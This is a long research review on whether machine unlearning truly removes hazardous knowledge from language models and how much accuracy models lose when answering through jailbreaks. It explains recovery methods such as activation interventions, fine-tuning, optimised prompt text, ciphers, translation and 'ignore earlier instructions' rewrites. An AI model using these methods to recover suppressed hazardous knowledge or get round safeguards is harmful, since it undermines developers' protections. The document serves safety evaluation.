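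Luck is unlikely to explain the TOFU results, because the model had to write out an answer. Clues in the prompts are a more serious concern, as with the attack that Diamant and colleagues dropped, because the model that wrote the prompts could see the hidden answer. Rybak and colleagues checked manually and found that the automatic judge gave its highest scores only to replies that contained the answer, but the prompts could still have helped. A real user without the answer would also have no score to guide the search and no way to tell when it had succeeded.

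One finding depends less on these problems. NPO and SimNPO scored similarly on the standard measures of forgetting, but the search recovered far more after NPO than after SimNPO on WMDP (60% compared with 33%), and far less on TOFU (36% compared with 60%). So neither a method's score on ordinary questions nor its resistance on a different set of facts predicts how well it will resist unusual questions.

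### Encodings

Almost all of this evidence concerns translation, rewording, added text and question format. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested Base64 or a cipher on an unlearned model. The prompts used by Doshi and Stickland (roughly 40), Jang and colleagues, and Lynch and colleagues include no encodings. The large literature on encoded requests concerns refusal training, and its success rates don't apply to unlearning.

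The choice of models may be part of the reason. Most experiments on unlearning use open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Models of this size often can't decode such text, so researchers couldn't tell from a failure to answer whether unlearning had worked.

*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) rewrites WMDP's cybersecurity questions in four ways: with obfuscated text, role-play, stories, and instructions to ignore earlier instructions. A technique that steers a model's activations as it runs, without changing the weights, lowered accuracy to 29.9% on the original questions, but accuracy was between 33% and 42% on the rewritten ones. With the paper's own method, which changes the weights, accuracy stayed at or below 25% on all four rewritten sets.

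The lower end of that recovery may not mean much. According to *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged 20 of a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions not to be dangerous. A model that lost only dangerous knowledge could still answer those 20. If it got 58% of them right, as the paper's original model did on the whole test, and guessed on the other 108, its score would be

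$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 30\%.$$

The realistic floor for this part of WMDP is therefore closer to 30% than to 25%, though it varies by model. A score of 33% is barely above that floor, while 42% is clearly above it.

More direct evidence comes from changing how text is split into tokens. A tokenizer normally splits a given text in one way, but the same characters can be split in other ways. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) reports that these alternative splits can recover knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. This is the closest published experiment to an encoding test, since the question's wording stays the same and only the tokens change. However, it requires control over the tokens, which someone typing into a chat window doesn't have.

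Changing a word's capitalization can change its tokens. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses ten harmless questions that happen to contain the word "Challenger" to test models trained to forget the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. With one unlearning method, the model gave plausible though often incorrect answers when the word was in lower case, but not when it was capitalized. The method had made the model react to a particular spelling rather than to the subject. Ten questions are too few to show how often this happens.

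Changing the script alters the tokens more thoroughly. *Linguistic Loopholes* describes a model that had unlearned a question about a fictional author's genre, written in Hindi with Latin letters. The likelihood it assigned to the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When the same question was written in Hindi's own script, the likelihood fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also treats script as a separate variable, with tests in Hindi and Chinese.

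Like the character-by-character answers in ORT, these results suggest that unlearning often depends on particular tokens. An encoding replaces nearly all of a question's tokens, so it might avoid whatever the unlearning training changed. But the model would have to decode the question internally, and a method such as RMU might still disrupt the decoded question. No experiment has yet measured which effect is larger.

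## Examining model internals to see whether knowledge was removed or hidden

Most reworded and translated questions recovered little knowledge from models unlearned with RMU. But when researchers made small changes inside one of those models, Zephyr-7B, it answered hazardous biology questions about as well as it had before unlearning. RMU had therefore suppressed the knowledge without removing it. Researchers disagree about how much this matters when users can only send prompts.

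### What white-box tests add

A black-box test can try only a tiny share of possible prompts. Zephyr-7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which allows $32{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{90}$ different 20-token prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that such strings far outnumber the particles in the known universe. The best score from any set of tested prompts is therefore only a lower bound on what some prompt could recover.

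White-box tests read or change a model's internals. A probe checks whether the activations contain the answer while the model processes a question. An intervention changes the activations as the model runs, to see whether something is blocking the answer. Further training changes the weights slightly, to see whether accuracy returns faster than the model could have learned the facts from scratch. As with prompts, a test is conclusive only if it recovers the knowledge without supplying the answers.

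### Why probes find so little after RMU

Li and colleagues found that probes of RMU models did only slightly better than guessing, and Jang and colleagues later found the same at every layer of Zephyr-7B. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens, a related tool that converts a layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the model's last. In the original Zephyr-7B, correct answers became readable at layer 19, and the best layer scored 66.2% on WMDP biology. After RMU, the best layer scored 31.8%.

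These results are weaker evidence of removal than they look, because a probe can find only what the model has computed for a particular question. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that linear probes can miss information present in the weights. Since RMU changes only a few early layers, any facts stored in later layers remain, but the noise it adds to the activations may stop the model from retrieving them.

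A probe's result can depend on the prompt. When Jang and colleagues tested an ELM model with irrelevant Hindi text before the questions, the probes' accuracy rose along with the model's. Adding the text didn't change the model's weights, so the knowledge must already have been there.

Some other unlearning methods leave traces that probes can detect even without such a prompt. *Suppression is not Deletion* examines code-writing models that had unlearned outdated software library functions, and reports that linear probes could still distinguish outdated usage from current usage. Making this distinction is easier than recalling how the old function worked, so the result shows that some knowledge remained but not how much.

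### Recovery from inside the model

Łucki and colleagues tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. They compared it with two versions they trained themselves, one with NPO and the other with DPO, an ordinary form of preference training that they used to teach the model to refuse questions on the same hazardous topics. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology. The table shows each altered model's score under each test, where the letter the model rated most probable always counted as its answer.

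| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Training on five forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Intervention on activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

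The intervention cancelled the main shift that unlearning had caused in each layer's activations, and it restored all the accuracy that RMU had removed. This is strong evidence that RMU suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it. The same correction applied to every question, so it probably could not have supplied the answers to 1,273 of them. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights also raised its score by 24 points, and the deletion is unlikely to have taught the model biology.

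The logit lens recovered less knowledge from the RMU model than from the model trained to refuse with DPO, but the other four tests recovered more. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning and refusal training share a basic weakness. The comparison somewhat favours refusal training, because the DPO model had also lost eight points on MMLU and may have been less able to answer any question. NPO, which they thought showed signs of deeper unlearning, resisted recovery better than RMU, but the same caution applies because it had lost six points on MMLU, compared with one for RMU.

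Newer unlearning methods can also resemble refusal training. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method cut the success rate of open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4% on a small Qwen model. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The paper acknowledges that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts.

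Łucki and colleagues also cite a simpler intervention by Arditi and Chughtai, which removed a single direction from the activations at every layer and reached 54.2%. The share of RMU's effect that it reversed was

$$\frac{54.2 - 29.9}{64.4 - 29.9} \approx 70\%.$$

Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU has a shallow part, which adds a lot of noise to the activations, and a deeper part, which keeps some knowledge inaccessible even after the noise is gone. The deeper part seemed larger in cybersecurity, where their intervention recovered only about 45% of the loss. But the intervention that Łucki and colleagues fitted to each layer recovered everything in biology, so the deeper part was harder to reverse but had not removed the knowledge either.

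An informal replication in 2026 found a similar split on Llama-3-8B. Removing one direction raised the RMU model's biology score from 28.0% to 53.9%, or 57% of the way back to the original, while removing control directions had no significant effect. The replication also recovered 64% of the lost score after NPO, though the NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the input, and 19% after a method that teaches a model to say it doesn't know.

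The replication then examined the RMU model's explanations for a small sample of questions that it newly answered correctly. Only 40% of the explanations supported the answer, compared with 63% for questions the model had answered correctly all along. Because some explanations in the second group also failed to support the answer, unlearning itself had probably caused some of the incoherence. Multiple-choice scores can therefore overstate how much usable knowledge an intervention brings back.

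### Further training on unrelated text

A model that trains on the forget set might relearn some of the answers. Five examples are too few to teach the answers to most of 1,273 questions, but they could account for part of the gain. If a model recovers the answers after training on unrelated text, they must have come from its own weights, so this is stronger evidence that it kept the knowledge.

Łucki and colleagues used ten examples from the retain set to raise biology accuracy to 61.6% in the RMU model, 57.0% in the refusal-trained model and 52.7% in the NPO model. MMLU scores fell by less than two points. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully. The retain set includes general biology, so the paper's description of it as "unrelated" is slightly overstated.

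General web text is a stricter choice of training data. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland trained their unlearned models on OpenWebText and then repeated the WMDP biology test.

| Model | Before unlearning | After LLMU and web text | After RMU and web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 66.3% | 66.2% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.0% | 72.7% | 72.0% |

Cybersecurity scores also returned to within one point of the originals. Web pages could contain an occasional relevant fact, but new learning would be unlikely to restore all the scores almost exactly. Doshi and Stickland concluded that the two methods leave the information in place and teach a model to filter out harmful questions.

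In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained unlearned models on text that was related to a missing fact but didn't contain it. In one example, before unlearning, the model could name two books by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After unlearning, when asked to complete the pair, it gave "Tensor Law" as the second title. The researchers then trained it on questions and answers that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*, and it produced *Le Petit Sultan* again. The second title can't be worked out from the first, so the model must have kept it.

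They also recovered the name "Hermione Granger" by training a model on passages from the Harry Potter books that left her out. Both kinds of test succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often as unlearning went further. Whether knowledge can be recovered therefore depends on the strength of unlearning as well as the method.

Unlearned knowledge can return without any training. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses a model to 4 bits per weight, a common way to run a large model on a small computer. Compression rounds the weights and adds no information about the unlearned subject.

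These results matter even to developers who aren't worried about attackers, because companies often keep training a model for ordinary reasons. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) argues that a score taken right after unlearning measures how deeply the knowledge is suppressed but doesn't predict whether later training will bring it back. Applying unlearning last, as Li and colleagues propose, would avoid that problem.

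### Training on some facts and testing others

Fast recovery is hard to interpret without knowing how quickly a model would learn the same material for the first time. One possible baseline is a model pretrained on data filtered to exclude the material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report that such models resist fine-tuning better than models that go through unlearning after pretraining. Filtered pretraining is expensive, but Deeb and Roger designed a test that doesn't need it.

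They first gave a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, $\theta$ the model's weights before unlearning and $U(\theta)$ the weights afterwards. Unlearning has removed the answer only if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if Al-Kuwaiti's year of birth had been 1957 instead of 1956, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

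Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so the test estimates it. The researchers took a set of independent facts, used unlearning on all of them, and divided them at random into two groups. They retrained the model on the first group and measured its accuracy on the second. If the facts really are independent, retraining cannot teach the second group. It can only undo a general tendency to hide such facts. The main measure was

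$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}},$$

with both accuracies measured on the second group. Retraining the original model too is a useful control, because practice with the question format might raise anyone's score.

Deeb and Roger applied RMU, Gradient Difference and training on wrong answers to Llama-3-8B. The facts included the years of 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They used ordinary prose for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. For all three methods, the recovery rate on facts from pretraining was at least 88% when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other questions by no more than 5%. They could still recover many of the years after stronger unlearning with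 RMU had lowered accuracy on other questions to 25%.

The 88% recovery rate needs a small correction for guessing. If the original model scored 70% on four-choice questions, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge would still be there.

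The result was different for invented facts. The researchers fine-tuned a model on randomly generated names and years of birth, then tried to make it unlearn them. The recovery rate was again high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods, close to what guessing would give. Facts learned in brief fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. If so, tests such as TOFU, which also add their facts by fine-tuning, could make unlearning look more durable than it is. However, this was only one dataset, and Hu and colleagues recovered facts of this kind after a different unlearning method.

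Two checks support the test. A model that had never seen the invented birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining, so the retraining taught it very little about the held-out ones. The researchers also deliberately hid birthdays in a model by teaching them to its first half and then applying unlearning only to its second half. Unlearning cut this model's accuracy to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

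A low recovery rate would still not prove that the facts were removed, because each fact could be hidden in a different way, and exposing some would then not expose the rest. The test also works only for separate facts. It can't easily show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, because practising one part of a skill usually improves the others.

### Whether the tests supply the answers

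In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that many recovery tests put new information into the model. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy on the other questions also rose significantly, although its original training data could not have included the answers. Regularities in the questions must have helped it guess. Some of the recovery that other researchers report on TOFU could have the same cause.

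They made a similar objection to optimised text. The text that Łucki and colleagues placed before each question had 100 tokens, so it could carry about

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

Specifying the right letter for 55% of about 1,300 questions takes

$$0.55 \times 1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}.$$

The text could therefore, in principle, have held the answers. But Łucki and colleagues optimised it on just six questions, and there is no obvious way for the answers to more than a thousand others to have got into it.

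To support their objection, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then used seven of the questions to optimise a text on that model. When they gave the text to the original Llama, which had not memorised the questions, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The text may have carried information from one model to the other, as they suggest, or it may have helped the original model use knowledge it already had. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

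Their objection is much weaker against the activation intervention, which adds no text, and against training on general web pages. They also mistakenly attribute RMU's recovery to 62.4% to five retain-set examples, which would make it especially clear evidence that the knowledge was hidden. Łucki and colleagues used forget-set examples for that figure, and their retain-set result was 61.6%, from ten examples.

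The recovered scores are a limited guide to what the model can do in practice. Feng and colleagues found that optimised text restored nearly all of the accuracy when they took the most probable letter as the answer, but helped little when the model had to write its answer out. Łucki and colleagues likewise noticed that such text let the RMU model hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

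### Whether white-box recovery matters for black-box use

Łucki and colleagues conclude from the white-box results that black-box tests are not enough to judge unlearning. On this view, RMU's resistance to reworded questions shows only that those rewordings failed, and others might work. Deeb and Roger cite human testers who extracted hazardous information from RMU models with handwritten jailbreaks, although many automated attacks had failed.

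The opposing argument is that the tests give an attacker powers most users lack. Li and colleagues designed RMU for a company that keeps its weights private, and a customer who can only type prompts cannot delete weights or alter activations. If people cannot realistically find a prompt that brings the knowledge back, suppression may be enough for that company.

Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removing the knowledge from a model. They still recommend testing whether it was removed, because resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and researchers have overestimated it before. This is a good reason to prefer removal, but it doesn't show that a model which fails their test is unsafe when users can access it only through a company's interface.

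Finding the optimised text required access to the model's internals, but anyone could then type it. This is a direct problem for models with public weights, but an attacker facing a private model would have to find such a text some other way.

To compare the two kinds of attack, Che and colleagues made 64 versions of Llama-3-8B with eight unlearning methods and added one that other researchers had released. They tested each version with five prompt attacks and six attacks on its internals. The table gives WMDP biology scores for the best version from each method. The original model scored 70%.

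| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best internal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

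In Jang and colleagues' experiments, models trained with Representation Rerouting and PullBack & proJect had kept their general ability and resisted reworded questions. But their scores on the knowledge they were meant to unlearn more than doubled when attacks changed the models' internals, so those experiments had not shown that the knowledge was removed. Only Tamper Attack Resistance withstood the internal attacks, and its models often struggled to write fluently. Fine-tuning was usually the most effective attack, and it needed no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples.

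These figures offer some support to both sides. Nearly all the models still contained the knowledge, but the prompt attacks recovered little of it, even those that used the models' internals to search for prompts. However, Łucki and colleagues reached 53.9% on a different base model with a prompt attack adapted to unlearning. They warn that RMU's noise can make standard versions of such attacks fail, so a low score may be the result of a poor search.

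Che and colleagues proposed using attacks on a model's internals as a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the researchers had not seen. A model that resists fine-tuning is therefore likely to resist prompts too. But a model that fails under fine-tuning may still resist prompts. For Representation Rerouting, the estimate was 38 points above anything the prompts achieved.

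An internal measure that required no attack would be easier to use. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) compare a model's activations on a question with its activations on the same question with the identifying names removed. They expected the differences to point in similar directions when the model knows the subject and to scatter when it doesn't. In ten models, the differences were more scattered for TOFU's invented authors than for Harry Potter. Part of this contrast may arise because the Harry Potter questions share one fictional world, while the TOFU questions concern several unconnected people.

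Across about 45 unlearned models, those with more scattered differences tended to reveal less when given worked examples, but the rank correlation of −0.51 is too weak to certify any one model. The direction of the correlation also depended on the kind of attack. Peleg and colleagues acknowledge that no method can directly observe what a model knows.

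## How much accuracy a model loses when it answers encoded prompts

A model may answer an encoded question badly, because it can make mistakes in decoding the text as well as in answering. If it does, a count of bypassed refusals overstates the danger. Research papers call the accuracy a model loses when it answers through a jailbreak the "jailbreak tax". Measured losses range from almost nothing to more than 90%. In the one family of models that researchers have tested with a large set of ciphers, the loss shrank as the models became more capable.

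Suppose a model can correctly answer 90 of 100 questions about TOFU's invented authors, and a developer then trains it to refuse them all. A user who encodes the questions gets 60 answers, 36 of them correct. The jailbreak has a success rate of 60%, but the model's accuracy on the questions it answers has fallen from 90% to 60%. The user gets 36 correct answers instead of 90, and can't easily tell them from the 24 wrong ones.

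### Replies that neither refuse nor help

The objection goes back to *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Yong and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 answered 43% of harmful requests translated into Scots Gaelic. When Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, GPT-4's replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

Souly and colleagues then built StrongREJECT, a test with 313 forbidden requests and an automatic grader. The grader is a language model that scores each reply as

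$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that agrees to help but offers nothing specific or convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal. The researchers compared several graders with the ratings that five people gave to 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, a check that counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a success overestimated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT's grader.

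Two further experiments tested whether jailbreaks themselves make answers worse. In one, the researchers applied 37 jailbreaks to the forbidden requests and sent the resulting prompts to Dolphin, an open model whose developers had trained away its refusals. In the other, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless MMLU questions and sent those to GPT-4o. Neither model had a reason to refuse, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that got the most replies out of safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers. This result covers very different kinds of jailbreak, so it gives no figure for encodings alone, although Souly and colleagues had the impression that unusual encodings were especially damaging.

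The measured success rate of translated requests can depend heavily on the grading method. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 requests into four low-resource languages and sent them to three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The success rate was 96.0% when they looked only for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when another language model applied StrongREJECT's criteria. They did not check that model's grades against human labels, so 2.7% may be too low. But they read one model's 50 final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is enough to discredit the 96.0% figure.

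Yong and colleagues had labelled such replies as unclear, so their results do not contain this error. They could still have counted vague answers as successes.

Some developers use StrongREJECT's requests without its measure of quality. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.2 describes an adapted version that grades replies only as unsafe or not. A result on that version is therefore another measure of refusals, not of answer quality.

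### Training models to refuse harmless questions

A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. Checking answers to dangerous questions takes expertise, and outside researchers rarely have a version of the model without safety training for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse questions whose answers the researchers could check. They used school and competition mathematics and 1,000 biology questions from WMDP, which has an answer key.

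The researchers produced the refusals in three ways. The simplest was a standing instruction not to answer questions on the subject. A stronger method was to fine-tune the model on thousands of questions paired with refusals, after which Llama-3.1-70B refused 95.5% of school mathematics problems. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded the problems to mention things such as bombs. To make sure that the rewording had not made the problems unsolvable, they made a second version about unicorns and other harmless oddities, and kept only problems that the model could solve in that version.

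They defined the capability cost as

$$\text{capability cost} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{original}}},$$

where $A_{\text{original}}$ is the model's accuracy before anyone made it refuse, and $A_{\text{jailbroken}}$ is its accuracy on the questions it answered through the jailbreak. Remaining refusals do not count as wrong answers, so the formula keeps ability separate from willingness.

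The loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama-3.1-70B originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. It lost up to 91% of that accuracy under PAIR, a jailbreak in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. At worst, it solved about 8% of the problems it answered. Fine-tuning the refusals away reduced accuracy very little, as did filling the prompt with examples of answered questions. The original refusal training therefore had not damaged the model's ability, and the losses came from the jailbreaks. Jailbreaks with similar success rates could reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

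PAIR was one of the two most effective methods in StrongREJECT's test of safety-trained models. The results are compatible, because StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing a reply is, and its requests are for information that anyone could find online within an hour. In a mathematics problem, changing one number makes the answer wrong. Some of the loss may have occurred because the second model changed the problem as it rewrote the prompt, before the target model received it.

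Nikolić and colleagues tested translation but no ciphers. On the hardest competition problems, translating the question cut Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by more than 40%. Most jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in the 405-billion-parameter Llama as in the 8-billion-parameter one, and the researchers concluded that more capable models do not lose less accuracy.

### Results on five Claude models

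Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, using more jailbreaks and newer models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested five of the company's models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They also tested Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort, which lets it write much more reasoning before it answers.

The researchers tested 28 jailbreaks, of which 19 used ciphers and nine used other techniques, such as role-play. Most of the 28 came from outside testers who had been trying to break Anthropic's safeguards, and the rest came from published research. The researchers applied each jailbreak to harmless questions from five multiple-choice tests of science, mainly biology. They also tried ten prompting strategies, such as asking for an explanation before the answer, and kept the best score for each jailbreak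 on each test. They did the same for the plain questions.

The next table averages the published scores over the five tests. The "through jailbreaks" column also averages over all 28 jailbreaks.

| Model | Plain questions | Through jailbreaks | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 points | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 points | 24.3% |
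| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 points | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 points | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 points | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 points | 7.7% |

The absolute loss is the difference between the two scores, and the relative loss is that difference as a share of the plain score. The two can rank the same results differently. On WMDP biology, Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1%. That is an absolute loss of 27.1 points and a relative loss of

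$$\frac{82.2 - 55.1}{82.2} \approx 33\%.$$

On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 39.1%. The absolute loss was smaller, at 25.5 points, but the relative loss was larger, at 39%, because the model started from a lower accuracy. The paper's headline figures of 33.1% and 7.7% are averages of relative losses. For Haiku 4.5, the 33.1% figure corresponds to a drop of about 20 percentage points.

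Most of the 7.7% for Opus 4.6 comes from one test. On CloningScenarios, which has multi-step problems about copying DNA, the model's score fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, a relative loss of 25%. Its average loss on the other four tests was 3.5%. The plain scores on CloningScenarios are all multiples of 1/33, so the test seems to contain only 33 questions, which would make each answer worth three points.

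The CloningScenarios results also show that relative loss can mislead as a measure of danger. With maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 improved from 62.7% to 73.2% on the jailbroken questions. Its relative loss still rose from 17% to 25%, because its score on the plain questions improved even more. An attacker cares about the accuracy that remains, and by that standard the stronger setting was worse for safety. On all five tests, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored higher on jailbroken questions than Sonnet 4.5 did on plain ones.

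Zhu and colleagues probably report smaller losses than most users would find, because they tried ten strategies and used the answer key to pick the best one in each case. They wanted to imitate an attacker who tunes a prompt for the best results, and no strategy was best in more than about a fifth of cases. They estimate that a single fixed strategy would have scored several points lower for most jailbreaks. However, their accuracy figures cover every question in a test, unlike those of Nikolić and colleagues, so a refusal would count as a wrong answer. If the models detected some of the jailbreaks and refused to answer, part of the measured loss came from refusals, and the true loss in ability was smaller.

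### Decoding and reasoning

More capable models lost less accuracy partly because they were better at decoding. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between decoding success and accuracy in the replies of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to GPQA Diamond questions. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Opus 4.5 is also better at GPQA Diamond without any cipher, which could account for part of the correlation.

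The results for individual jailbreaks fit the same explanation. On nearly every jailbreak, more capable models lost no more accuracy than less capable ones. For role-play and other methods that leave the question readable, the loss dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed small. For complex ciphers, the loss declined more gradually, and a few ciphers still reduced every model's accuracy considerably.

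Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt tended to cause larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The losses were not significantly related to how improbable the text was under a language model. This is some evidence that length, more than rarity, explains why Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on one cipher in Maskey and colleagues' test. Rarity could still matter, because a cipher can be rare in the training data and still produce repetitive, predictable text.

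A model that has decoded a question correctly may still reason about it less well. Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning each test needs by comparing the models' best scores on plain questions with their scores when they had to answer immediately. The table shows this gain next to the relative loss in accuracy, averaged over all six rows of the earlier table.

| Test | Gain from reasoning | Relative loss through jailbreaks |
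|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1.1 points | 12.0% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 6.8 points | 11.6% |
| VCT (virology, text questions only) | 7.5 points | 19.3% |
| CloningScenarios | 17.2 points | 24.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.7 points | 21.8% |

The loss on GPQA Diamond was nearly twice the loss on WMDP biology, which mostly tests recall. The pattern was clearest for Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus models. Haiku 4.5 lost between 30% and 39% on every test, probably because it often failed to decode the question before it could reason about it. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because there are only five tests, which also differ in subject and length.

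They propose that handling a complicated prompt takes up capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then build up over successive steps. They did not test this, but they cite earlier work in which models could translate a cipher accurately yet struggled to reason in it.

Nikolić and colleagues found that models did not lose more accuracy as the mathematics got harder, and with PAIR the loss was largest on the school problems. Their tests all required calculation, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared calculation with recall, so the two results do not directly conflict.

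The disagreement about model size may also come from how the prompts were rewritten. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and reversible ciphers, which preserve the whole question for any model able to read it. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the prompt, and if that model garbles the question, a more capable target cannot recover what is missing. This would not explain every jailbreak that Nikolić and colleagues tested. The Llama models they compared may also have differed less in ability than Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 do.

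### Longer tasks

The loss was much larger when a model had to work through a cipher for many steps. Zhu and colleagues tried nine of the jailbreaks, five of them with ciphers, on an internal biology test in which the model acts as an agent. It searches the web, hands parts of the task to other copies of itself and writes up an answer. They used a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. Its score fell from 58.6% on plain tasks to about 35% on average with the jailbreaks, a relative loss of 40%. The ordinary Opus 4.6 had lost about 11% on the multiple-choice tests.

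The figures behind the average range from 2% to 76%, and each is based on only 30 tasks. For the cipher jailbreaks, the researchers told the agent to do all its work in the cipher, but it did so in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher. An agent that complied fully might do worse, while a better-designed prompt might preserve more of its ability. The researchers also attribute one of the large losses to text that interfered with the task's instructions, which an attacker could probably fix. They present the 40% figure as preliminary, but it does suggest that results from single questions should not be applied to long projects.

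### Limits of multiple-choice tests

Guessing earns 25% on WMDP because the questions are multiple choice, so percentage losses calculated from raw accuracy are too low. Haiku 4.5 lost 27.1 of the 57.2 points it had scored above guessing, a loss of 47% instead of 33%. The correction widens the gap between the models, since it raises the loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking only from 2% to 3%.

The models also received the answer options in plain text. A model that decoded half a question could use the options to work out the rest, or rule out the implausible ones. A person with a real question has no options to supply, so the model would have to write the answer itself. It might also have to reply in a cipher, which adds another chance for error.

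Zhu and colleagues assumed that jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy on dangerous questions about as much as on harmless ones. They measured the loss in accuracy separately from whether a jailbreak gets past the classifiers that screen a deployed model's conversations, so a jailbreak that reduces accuracy only slightly may still fail to get past them.

### Newer models and other developers

Like the contrast between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on Base64, results from other developers' models support the link between general ability and decoding. However, these results mostly measure decoding alone. *CipherBank* (2025), which tests decryption, reports a large gap between the chat models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, though both kinds had clear weaknesses.

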